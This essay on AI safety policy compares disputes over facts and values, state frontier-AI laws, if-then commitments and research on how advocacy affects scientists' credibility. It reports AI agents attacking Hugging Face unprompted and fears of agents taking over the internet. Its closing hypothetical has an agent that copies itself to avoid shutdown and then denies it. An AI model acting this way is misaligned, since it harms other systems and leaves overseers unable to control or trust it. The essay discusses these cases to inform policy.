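Nearly everyone wants governments to hear about dangerous AI accidents, but people want very different things from superintelligence. So the dispute can be about facts for one AI bill and about values for another. The table places seven decisions in Thompson and Tuden's grid of agreement on values and facts.

| Decision | Do people want the same outcome? | How certain are the facts? | Method the grid suggests |
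|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies report serious incidents | Yes. Hardly anyone wants a dangerous failure to stay secret. | Fairly certain. Reports are cheap, and other dangerous industries already file them. | Computation |
| Stop AI from helping people make biological weapons | Yes. Hardly anyone wants these weapons to be easier to make. | Uncertain. Experts disagree about how much AI adds to a search engine, and how much harmless research a filter would block. | Judgement |
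| Test the most advanced models before release | Mostly. People want to catch dangerous models, but would accept different delays. | Uncertain. Nobody knows how often the tests miss something. | Judgement |
| Let companies publish model weights | Partly. Some people fear misuse most, and others fear that a few companies will control AI. | Uncertain. Open models help attackers and defenders, and nobody knows which they help more. | Judgement for a single model, inspiration for a general rule |
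| Set an acceptable level of risk | No. People weigh wealth, longer lives and future generations differently. | Certainty about the size of the risk would not settle the limit. | Compromise |
| Pause development | Partly. People would give up different amounts of medical progress or national power. | Uncertain. China might not stop, and safety researchers might not make good use of the time. | Inspiration |
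| Ban superintelligence | No, if the ban is permanent. | Uncertain. Nobody knows whether people could build it safely or enforce a ban. | Inspiration |

These placements are rough and can change. If AI safety tests became as reliable as crash tests for cars, testing before release would become a matter of computation.

A legislature can set an acceptable level of risk without knowing how large the risk is. For example, a town with a sea wall can decide how often it will accept flooding before its engineers agree on how high the sea is likely to rise.

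Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download the model, run it in private and remove its safeguards, and the company can't undo the release. People who fear a pandemic and people who fear a monopoly could both support releasing a model that tests had shown to be harmless, but if the model were dangerous, they would have to decide which fear matters more.

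Opposition to a pause also mixes facts and values. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so his opposition depends in large part on a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this forecast more than he argues for it.

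But Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By September 2026 he wanted one, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. If his account is sincere, new facts changed the policy he wanted while his values stayed the same.

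Whether a ban on superintelligence rests on shared values depends on when the ban would end. Even people who look forward to rule by a benevolent AI could support a temporary ban, but only those who would refuse a safe superintelligence have reason to support a permanent one.

### What three states have passed

Sanders and Casar's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has not become law, but three large states have passed narrower laws. California's came first, on 29 September 2025, when no other state had a statute specifically about the safety of "frontier" AI (the most advanced systems), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires developers to publish a framework for managing risk and to report critical safety incidents, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent,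 according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation.

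Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois legislators modelled their law on the other two. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It requires independent outsiders to audit developers' safety practices every year. Edinger (2026) notes in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that it passed with broad support.

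These laws mostly require companies to provide information, and based on the table, we would expect people to agree on that. Even rival governments seem able to agree on sharing information. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Under California's law, each developer explains in its own framework how it assesses and reduces risk. Developers, rather than the legislature, therefore decide the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. This probably made the law easier to pass, but if a developer promises very little, an audit can only check whether it kept those minimal commitments.

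### When the objection is about money

Companies need a law to make them report dangerous failures, even if almost everybody wants to know about them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains that an engineer who emails her supervisor about a flaw creates a document that a lawyer can later use against the company, and that common legal advice warns firms about this. Managers who share everyone else's values and sincerely want a safe product therefore still have an interest in keeping few records of its dangers.

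One way to tell an interest from a value is to ask whether compensation would remove the objection. A company that objects to the cost of audits should stop objecting if the government pays for them. Someone who thinks the government has no business supervising research will object however much it pays.

Politicians often accuse their opponents of protecting an interest. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president had not passed one like it because many of them "are captive to special interests." A governor's remark about his opponents is weak evidence of their motives, although the AI industry does spend heavily on elections.

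Companies can also have an interest in supporting restrictions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. An industry-wide slowdown might benefit the leading company. This is a good reason to let someone outside the industry set the pace and check that companies keep to it, even if Amodei is right.

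### Agreeing in advance on what to do

People who share values but disagree about a forecast can sometimes avoid arguing about it by making an "if-then" commitment, in which they decide in advance how they will respond to a particular finding. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, nobody outside the company will get access to it until its safeguards withstand attack by expert testers. Several AI companies have published commitments of this kind, and a legislature could make them compulsory.

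Suppose a law requires a developer to withhold an AI for a year if outside testers find that it can copy itself, acquire resources and resist a shutdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the median sceptic gave such a finding a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. If withholding the AI would cost $10 billion, the sceptic should expect the law to cost $100 million on average, while the concerned participant should expect it to cost $2.5 billion. The sceptic therefore has less reason to worry about the law's cost. Both should expect an immediate pause to cost the full $10 billion.

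But the two sides still have to agree on what action to take and how strong the evidence for it must be. Even after such a finding, the median sceptic would put the risk of an existential catastrophe at only 1 per cent, and some sceptics might not accept a year's delay for a risk that small. With an if-then commitment, the two sides still have to settle these disagreements, but they do so before anyone knows which company will suffer.

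The trigger also has to come early enough. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. A rule that took effect only after that would be useless. And if a dangerous model passes the tests meant to trigger the rule, the rule never takes effect.

### Laws that produce evidence

Governments can also use the law to get the evidence they lack. They can require companies to test models before release and to disclose how much time and access the testers had, and they can collect reports of harm afterward. They can also protect outside researchers, who often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether it would help a criminal. Getting around safeguards usually breaks the company's terms of service, so the company can ban or sue the researchers.

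The most useful evidence is about marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do. If novices with an AI model get no closer to making a virus than novices with a search engine, restricting the model will achieve little. If they get much closer, both sceptics and people worried about AI can recognise that legislators have a reason to act.

Casper and colleagues object that demands for evidence can be used to delay action. They mainly criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wrote that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Tobacco companies once made much the same argument. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco, later admitted that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay." Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 had business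 affiliations, such as a senior job at Meta, that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the omission doesn't show that the argument is mistaken.

Their better argument is that the available evidence is biased. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and companies choose what to disclose. An unprecedented disaster also leaves no record until it happens, so a government that waits for direct evidence of an AI catastrophe will get it too late. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew safely nine times, which encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before it exploded on its tenth flight.

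Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do their work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can justify delaying substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once. They list 15 process rules for AI, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, the European Union had nine of them fully in place, and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

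People who demand strong evidence and people who distrust that demand can support many of the same laws. They disagree about what to do about the most dangerous systems before such evidence is available. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model by mistake "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. That argument is convincing for registration, but it would be much less convincing for a ban on release, because a mistaken ban could keep a useful medical system from patients.

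### California's two bills

California has more or less tried both approaches. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which, according to Fisher Phillips, required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing, and made developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful (strict liability). Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Fisher Phillips also mentions fears that the bill would make California less competitive.

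Under Casper and colleagues' distinction, the lack of evidence was a fair reason to hesitate over strict liability but a poor reason to reject compulsory tests, which would have supplied some of that evidence. Their objection fits the case well in this respect, because the demand for evidence delayed its collection.

But Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, received it in June 2025, and signed SB 53 three months later. The delay was about a year, far shorter than the decades that tobacco companies gained. The new law was much weaker, with no compulsory tests or shutdown mechanisms. A California Assembly analysis describes it as "very light-touch".

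California's SB 53 has a serious gap as a source of evidence. Companies send incident reports, and summaries of how dangerous their unreleased models might be, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts such reports from the rules that let citizens read government records. The exemption may stop criminals from learning about a weakness, but it also prevents independent researchers from noticing when several companies have had the same accident.

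The attack on Hugging Face came in July 2026, six months after the law took effect. The evaluation group METR investigated and published an account of what the agents had done. This was much better evidence than Newsom had in 2024, but nobody had agreed in advance how to respond to such evidence. Amodei thought the whole industry now had a reason to slow down, but Karpf took Amodei's essay as a reason to stop trusting men like him with so much power.

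An if-then rule could have prevented some of this argument, but few legislators in 2025 would have imagined a swarm of AI agents breaking into another company during a test. If-then commitments suit dangers that people can describe in advance, such as AI helping someone make a virus. Reporting rules can reveal dangers that nobody foresaw, but they don't settle how to respond. California had reporting rules without if-then commitments, so the evidence led to a new dispute about what to do.

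### Agreeing for different reasons

Evidence and if-then rules are less useful to people whose values conflict, but these people may still agree on a particular measure for different reasons. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended such agreements to researchers divided over whether to focus on AI's present harms or its long-term dangers. The idea comes from constitutional law, where people use it when a problem is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying disagreement soon. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

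Stix and Maas suggest several policies that could attract this kind of support. For example, people who want privacy now can support limits on AI surveillance alongside people who fear that a government will one day use such tools to impose its values forever, without either group having to persuade the other.

They point to the 1950s and 1960s, when technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals, and their ideas helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to shape policy. Two or three selected cases can't show that unity explains the different outcomes, especially since the missile treaty also depended on both governments wanting it.

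A more recent example concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. Casar wants to ban superintelligence, and Amodei runs a company that many people expect to build it. Yet *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) reports that Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". For now, the two could support some of the same restrictions.

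Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle. This one might break if researchers found a safe way for AI to improve itself, because Amodei and Casar want the speed limit for different purposes. Amodei would presumably want to lift it. Casar might want to keep it, because safe self-improvement would still lead to the superintelligence he wants to ban.

An agreement can also be too vague to be useful, and it does harm if it makes people think they have settled something they haven't. Both men could sign a statement that AI must not improve itself "without human control", then disagree about whether one engineer supervising 10,000 agents counts as control. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements about specific measures, such as a certificate that requires particular tests, rather than principles such as "responsible AI".

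A third danger is that two groups settle for a weak measure they can both accept and never find the better one that a longer argument would have revealed. Even a precise agreement can break down when the budget is limited. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about loss of control can both vote for annual audits, but if the auditors have time to test for only one of these, the two will disagree again over how to spend the budget.

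### Preparing for things to go wrong

People who disagree about how to prevent dangerous AI may find it easier to agree on preparing for the harm it could do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central." They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a society can't rely only on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands, and must also limit the damage when those efforts fail.

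A company that sells made-to-order DNA, for instance, can check each order against the genes of dangerous viruses, which would stop some attackers whichever AI model they used. Software firms can repair old flaws before an AI finds them. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of essential services in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A water company that lets AI run its pumps could keep enough trained staff to run them by hand.

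Measures like these don't require an agreed probability of catastrophe. As Casper and colleagues note, Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI isn't meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. Someone who agrees with them can still support DNA screening, and so can someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent. Screening would also stop a terrorist who had no AI. People on opposite sides of the dispute over publishing model weights can support screening too.

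But people who want to make resilience the main defence are relying on a forecast that society will have time to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet. With Bommasani, they now argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They also report an early experiment in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it helps to build its successors. Both observations can be true, since an AI that can't write a good paper alone may still save researchers a lot of work. But they suggest very different estimates of how long a country has to prepare.

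Resilience is also a better defence against some catastrophes than others. Screening DNA orders, for example, is useful against a small group that wants to release a virus, but offers little protection against AI agents that run the laboratories and the screening software themselves. Someone who mainly fears a loss of control can reasonably vote for resilience and still think most of the danger would remain.

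Agreement on resilience measures is therefore likely to break down when people treat them as a substitute for restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI can gain valuable time, but criticise people who treat slowing it as the main way to keep society safe. Suppose two senators vote for a bill to screen DNA orders. One then argues that companies can safely publish their models' weights because the screening will catch anyone who misuses them. The other supported the bill only because she expected some dangerous models to leak. She still wants to ban companies from publishing them, so the two senators disagree about restrictions even though they agreed about screening.

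## Do researchers lose credibility when they advocate?

In experiments on climate change and health, scientists rarely lost the public's trust just by recommending a policy. They lost much more trust when they supported a politician, at least among the other side's voters.

A researcher who testifies for a bill to screen DNA orders is no longer a science arbiter, and many scientists think she will lose credibility. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes a fear that the public will stop believing scientists who take sides and a fear that colleagues will doubt those scientists can produce objective work. Experimenters can test the first fear by showing different people the same scientist making different statements.

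### Dr Wilson's Facebook post

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Each post promoted an interview with Wilson, but his message varied. In the most neutral version, he reported recent evidence about climate change. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without saying what kind, called for lower emissions from coal power plants, or called for more nuclear plants. Readers then rated his credibility and that of scientists in general. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, describes the experiment.

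Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for nuclear power, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Trust in other scientists hardly changed. Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* reports that readers saw more political motive and more intent to persuade in some of the stronger statements, but mostly didn't find him less credible because of it.

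Wilson was no more credible when he compared policies, as an honest broker would, than when he argued for cutting emissions from coal. This counts against the idea that neutrality makes researchers more trusted.

The test was mild, though. Readers saw only a post about an interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated, so some of them may have trusted him too little for advocacy to make much difference. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results in a commentary, but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to speak without considering the repercussions.

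### It depends on the policy

Kotcher's group then tested whether nuclear power had hurt Wilson's credibility because it was controversial. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 Americans a newspaper article in which Wilson discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some people read only about the dangers. Others also read a mild proposal to warn the public, or a stronger one to regulate. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the stronger one was a law requiring all Americans to get a yearly flu shot.

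Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, compared with giving the facts alone. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers generally call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect and 0.8 a large one. None of the other three regulations lowered his credibility, and the one on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points. The mild proposals on severe weather and climate change also raised it by nearly 0.3 points.

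Controversy alone can't explain this pattern. Readers thought the climate regulation almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots, yet proposing it didn't lower Wilson's credibility. Perhaps people react more strongly to a law that would require them to get an injection. Beall and colleagues also found that the effect of a proposal on Wilson's credibility depended partly on whether people thought he wanted to serve the public.

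Advocating an uncontroversial cause may even help a researcher's credibility. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based directly on Pielke's roles. In it, 996 Dutch adults read a text by a professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he was an arbiter and gave only facts. In another he was an advocate who told everyone to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every version, and the advocate scored slightly higher, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and caring.

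However, readers who worried little about climate change trusted the advocate slightly less than the arbiter, while those who worried a lot trusted him slightly more. The advocate kept his credibility but didn't seem to gain any influence, since his readers felt no more called upon to dig up their tiles than the arbiter's readers did.

### What people say they want

Surveys also find that much of the public accepts advocacy, sometimes more readily than scientists do. In 2021 Viktoria Cologna and her colleagues published a survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany. According to an article by one of the researchers in Scientific American, 74 per cent of the Americans and 70 per cent of the Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Only 59 per cent of the American scientists surveyed agreed. Van Sebille and colleagues report that, in the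 same study, advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. This matters to an arbiter, who must seem objective as well as honest to be useful.

Cologna later led a much larger survey. Social Science Space's *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (2025) reports that it covered 71,922 people in 68 countries, most of whom had fairly high trust in scientists and wanted them to take an active part in policymaking. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of that survey's respondents supported advocacy by scientists and 20 per cent opposed it.

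The averages hide a party divide in the United States. In another survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of Democrats but only 35 per cent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In April 2020, 81 per cent of Germans agreed that political decisions about Covid should be based on science, but respondents were more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics, according to *An anchor in troubled times*.

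Cologna et al. (2025) warn that even a small distrustful minority can matter, especially if it includes people with power over policy. For example, an AI researcher could keep most voters' trust but lose that of the committee chair who decides whether a bill she supports gets a vote.

### *Nature* endorses a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how news of the endorsement affected people's trust. The experiment, run in summer 2021, included 4,260 American adults, of whom 3,885 preferred either Biden or Trump. Half of them read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

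The table shows how much the endorsement changed each group's answers, in standard deviations. Among Biden supporters, only the first change is too large to attribute to chance.

| | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
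| Asked to read *Nature* on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |

Trump supporters already thought *Nature* less well informed than Biden supporters did, and the endorsement more than tripled that gap. It also made Trump supporters less likely to choose *Nature* as a source. Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, while the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the new design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement.

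*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden barely changed anyone's opinion of how he and Trump would handle the pandemic or use science. Another study, described in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, also found that endorsements by scientific journals reduced trust in science, most of all among conservatives.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure there had been one. Zhang takes this as evidence that people had learned something new about the journal and were not just reacting to a reminder of politics. If that is right, an organisation known for neutrality would lose the most trust by taking sides.

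The experiment can't show how long the distrust lasted. It also can't show whether *Nature* would have done as much damage by criticising Trump's pandemic policy without endorsing his opponent, which is the choice many advisers face.

### Party politics on social media

*Nature* differed from Dr Wilson in being an institution and in supporting a candidate. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) helps to separate these differences because it studied individual scientists who revealed their politics on Twitter. It found that 44 per cent of nearly 98,000 American academics had expressed an opinion on at least one of five divisive subjects, such as abortion or immigration, between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7 per cent of other American users.

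Alabrese and colleagues then invented academics, gave them political social media posts based on real ones, and asked 1,700 Americans to rate the academics. The table compares each kind of academic with one who seemed politically neutral.

| Academic's posts | Credibility | Readers' willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −11% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −5% |
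| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave much the same results. So individual academics also lose credibility when they take a party's side, and they lose more for strong posts than for moderate ones. The effect depends heavily on the audience's party. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic academics about equally and trusted Republican ones less, while Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans.

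Scientists who kept quiet about politics could still lose credibility. In a further test, Republicans found economists less credible for merely sharing research that clashed with Republican views on a politically charged subject, even when the economists gave no sign of supporting a party. This finding fits Pielke's warning that scientists can't stay out of the argument once an issue is heavily politicised. It also means that an advocate on such an issue should be compared with a scientist who has already lost some people's trust by publishing.

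However, scientists seem to overestimate how much credibility they lose by advocating. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the loss, and the scientists expected a larger one than the experiment showed.

### Rallies and arrests

Protest is a more confrontational kind of advocacy, and the evidence on it is mixed. Thürmer and colleagues asked 491 Americans to read profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and talked to the media. Readers rated the activist's competence at 5.44 on a seven-point scale and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They agreed with both about equally. The activist also said that he or she saw no strong divide between research and activism, whereas the other claimed to be a neutral expert, so readers may have objected to the activist's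 statement more than to the rallies.

A second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist who had been arrested for blocking a train with one who taught and organised lectures. Participants rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.7 out of 10 and the other's at 8.2, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They also trusted the arrested scientist's field less, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were greatest among people who already trusted science least, who are presumably the people an activist most needs to persuade.

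Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no such harm to the field. They gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or joined it, and in others no scientist appeared. Trust in environmental scientists was the same whichever version people read, and so was support for drilling.

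The studies' designs probably explain some of the difference. Thürmer and colleagues showed every participant both scientists, which made the contrast between a teacher and someone who had been arrested hard to miss. Dablander and colleagues showed each participant a single article, as a newspaper would, but every article described a protest, so they couldn't compare their protesting scientist with one who hadn't protested.

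### Is it safer to hide one's values?

Pielke prefers open advocacy to stealth advocacy, but *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists who publicly acknowledged their values sometimes seemed less credible. The effect depended on whether the audience shared those values, whether the scientist's conclusion went against them, and whether the scientist was summarising evidence or recommending a policy. A researcher who says she loves new technology but thinks a model is too dangerous to release may therefore seem more credible than one who says she has always disliked new technology.

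But a scientist who hides her values also takes a risk. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people were led to think that climate scientists want to inform the public, and others that they want to persuade it. Both groups trusted a message more when it matched the aim they expected. Stealth advocates create a mismatch if anyone finds them out, and the Trump supporters whom *Nature* took by surprise reacted worst. A scientist who admits her values loses a little trust at once, but one who hides them may lose a great deal years later.

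### What carries over to AI

These experiments were about climate change, health and elections, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. The difference between supporting a policy and supporting a party should apply to AI too, since it doesn't depend on the subject. Most voters in both American parties want stricter regulation of AI, so a researcher who argues for incident reports or safety tests probably risks about as much credibility as Dr Wilson did when he proposed warnings about severe weather. Arguing for a pause or a ban could damage her credibility more, but the experiments don't show that every controversial proposal has that effect.

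Attacking Trump's AI policy would be riskier, because the parties disagree about that far more than about safety. A safety organisation that pays for election campaigns is also more like *Nature* than Wilson, and it could harm researchers who had no part in the decision. Zhang thinks *Nature* may have damaged trust in other scientists because people see such a famous journal as representing all of science. AI safety is a small field, and a voter who has heard of only one organisation in it may judge the rest of the field by that organisation.

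Many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose products they study. Beall and colleagues review research that found that the public trusts university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom it sees as more interested in personal gain. People also tend to distrust speakers who argue for their own interests and to trust those who argue against their own interests. An employee who says her company's model is safe should therefore be less convincing than a professor who says the same thing, but she may be more convincing than the professor if they both say it is dangerous.

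That prediction depends on what listeners think the company wants. An employee who calls for strict rules seems brave if they believe the rules would cost the company money, but sounds like a lobbyist if they believe the rules would protect its lead over competitors, as Karpf suspects of Anthropic's proposed slowdown. Some may even take a warning that a model is frighteningly powerful as an advertisement for it. Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to a company employee, a professor, and a former employee who had given up her shares, and by telling some readers that the proposed law would hurt the company and others that it would help.

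Legislators may judge advisers differently from the public. The experiments measured trust among ordinary citizens and, in one part of Alabrese and colleagues' study, journalists. Unlike someone reading a single Facebook post, a legislator can question an adviser and check her past claims. For example, the two congressional staff directors who turned to lobbyists for scientific advice cared more about accuracy than neutrality.

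## How should AI safety researchers engage under each diagnosis?

Researchers who advise governments about AI catastrophe usually need to do more than report the facts, and what they should add depends on the kind of dispute. They should judge which account is most likely when people share values but are unsure of the facts. If people's values conflict, researchers should explain how each policy would affect what each side cares about. Many AI bills involve both kinds of dispute, so advisers also need to make clear which one they are addressing.

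### When people want the same thing

Suppose every member of a legislature wants to stop AI from helping someone make a virus, and they disagree only about how much it helps. Under Pielke's rule, such high uncertainty calls for more than a science arbiter. If a legislator asks whether anyone has ever used AI to start an epidemic, the arbiter can answer no, and the legislator may leave reassured without learning that experts disagree about next year's models.

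A researcher in this position should volunteer the rival accounts, say which she finds more likely and why, and describe an experiment that could distinguish between them. She can also argue hard for her own account.

A committee should reach a joint judgement, because a legislature can't do much with ten separate opinions. Before the discussion starts, each member could write down how likely she thinks the danger is, and how likely it would have to be for her to support a restriction. If seven of the ten favour a restriction, the legislature can see whether they think the danger is more likely than the other three do, or are just less willing to accept the risk.

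Campaigners have little reason here to attack their opponents' motives. They would do better to demand laws that produce evidence, and commitments about what to do if that evidence points to danger.

### When people want different things

People who mainly fear a catastrophe might support a law that would let only two companies train the largest AI systems, while people who mainly fear a dictatorship might oppose it. Another study won't make them agree, and a government that commissions one may only be delaying its decision.

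A researcher should help legislators find out about a law's consequences, including those she doesn't study. If she works on loss of control and knows nothing about dictatorship, she should tell them so and suggest someone who studies it. Otherwise they may take her silence to mean that the law wouldn't make dictatorship more likely.

A committee needs members with different values, or it may leave some options off the list it gives the legislature. It should act as an honest broker unless the legislature can't choose and asks for a single rule. The committee can then negotiate one, as the Warnock Commission did with its limit on embryo research, but it should admit that the rule reflects what its members would settle for as well as what they know.

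A campaigner should be open about the future she wants and look for measures her opponents could support for their own reasons. She shouldn't expect everyone who dislikes AI to join one movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, communities protesting against a data centre, and researchers writing about the singularity.

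### When it depends on the question

A bill that requires outside testing, like many of the policies compared earlier, raises questions of both fact and value. Legislators have to ask whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, how much delay that would justify, and who should have the power to hold a model back. A researcher who builds such tests is an expert on whether they work, but she has no more authority than any other citizen on how long patients should wait for a medical AI.

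A committee can give these questions to different people. Engineers could estimate how many dangerous models the tests would miss, and a panel that includes patients and business owners could consider how much delay is tolerable. The two groups would still have to talk, because the engineers need to know, before they design the tests, which failures people most want to avoid.

Campaigners can ask people who disagree about superintelligence to support the same law on incident reports. But a campaigner who also wants a permanent ban would mislead her allies if she let them think she wanted only the reports.

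### A worrying result at a hearing

Suppose a university researcher tests a company's new AI agent in a simulated office. She tells it that the staff will shut it down that evening. In 12 of 200 trials, the agent copies itself to another computer and then denies doing so. When she adds an instruction forbidding this, it happens in one trial of 200. A senate committee is considering a bill that would require three months of outside testing before companies release such agents, and it invites her to a hearing.

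As an arbiter, she reports both results. She adds that she designed the trials to tempt the agent, so it might behave this way less often in a real office. She also says she can't tell whether the agent knew it was in a simulation. A senator asks whether the company's own tests would have found the problem, and she explains that none of them involved a shutdown.

Then the chair asks whether the agent is too dangerous to release. A strict arbiter has to decline to answer, because the answer depends on how much danger is acceptable. Alvarez recalls in *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* that the climate scientist Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 IPCC report, took the same position on it and called the question of what to do "a societal choice."

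That answer is honest, but the chair can't interpret the number. The agent may have acquired a goal that a shutdown would block, or it may have imitated stories in its training data about machines that refuse to be switched off. The extra instruction may be enough if the agent was imitating stories, but if it has such a goal, the instruction may only have made it more careful about when to act.

As a broker, the researcher would compare several policies under both explanations. The company could release the agent with the extra instruction, which would take little effort but might give false comfort. Releasing the agent only to supervised customers would limit the damage while everyone learned more. Three months of outside tests might expose a hidden goal, but they could also miss it, and they would probably be wasted if the agent was only imitating stories. A witness can't make this comparison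 well in five minutes, and a group that included someone who thought her result was a fluke would do it better.

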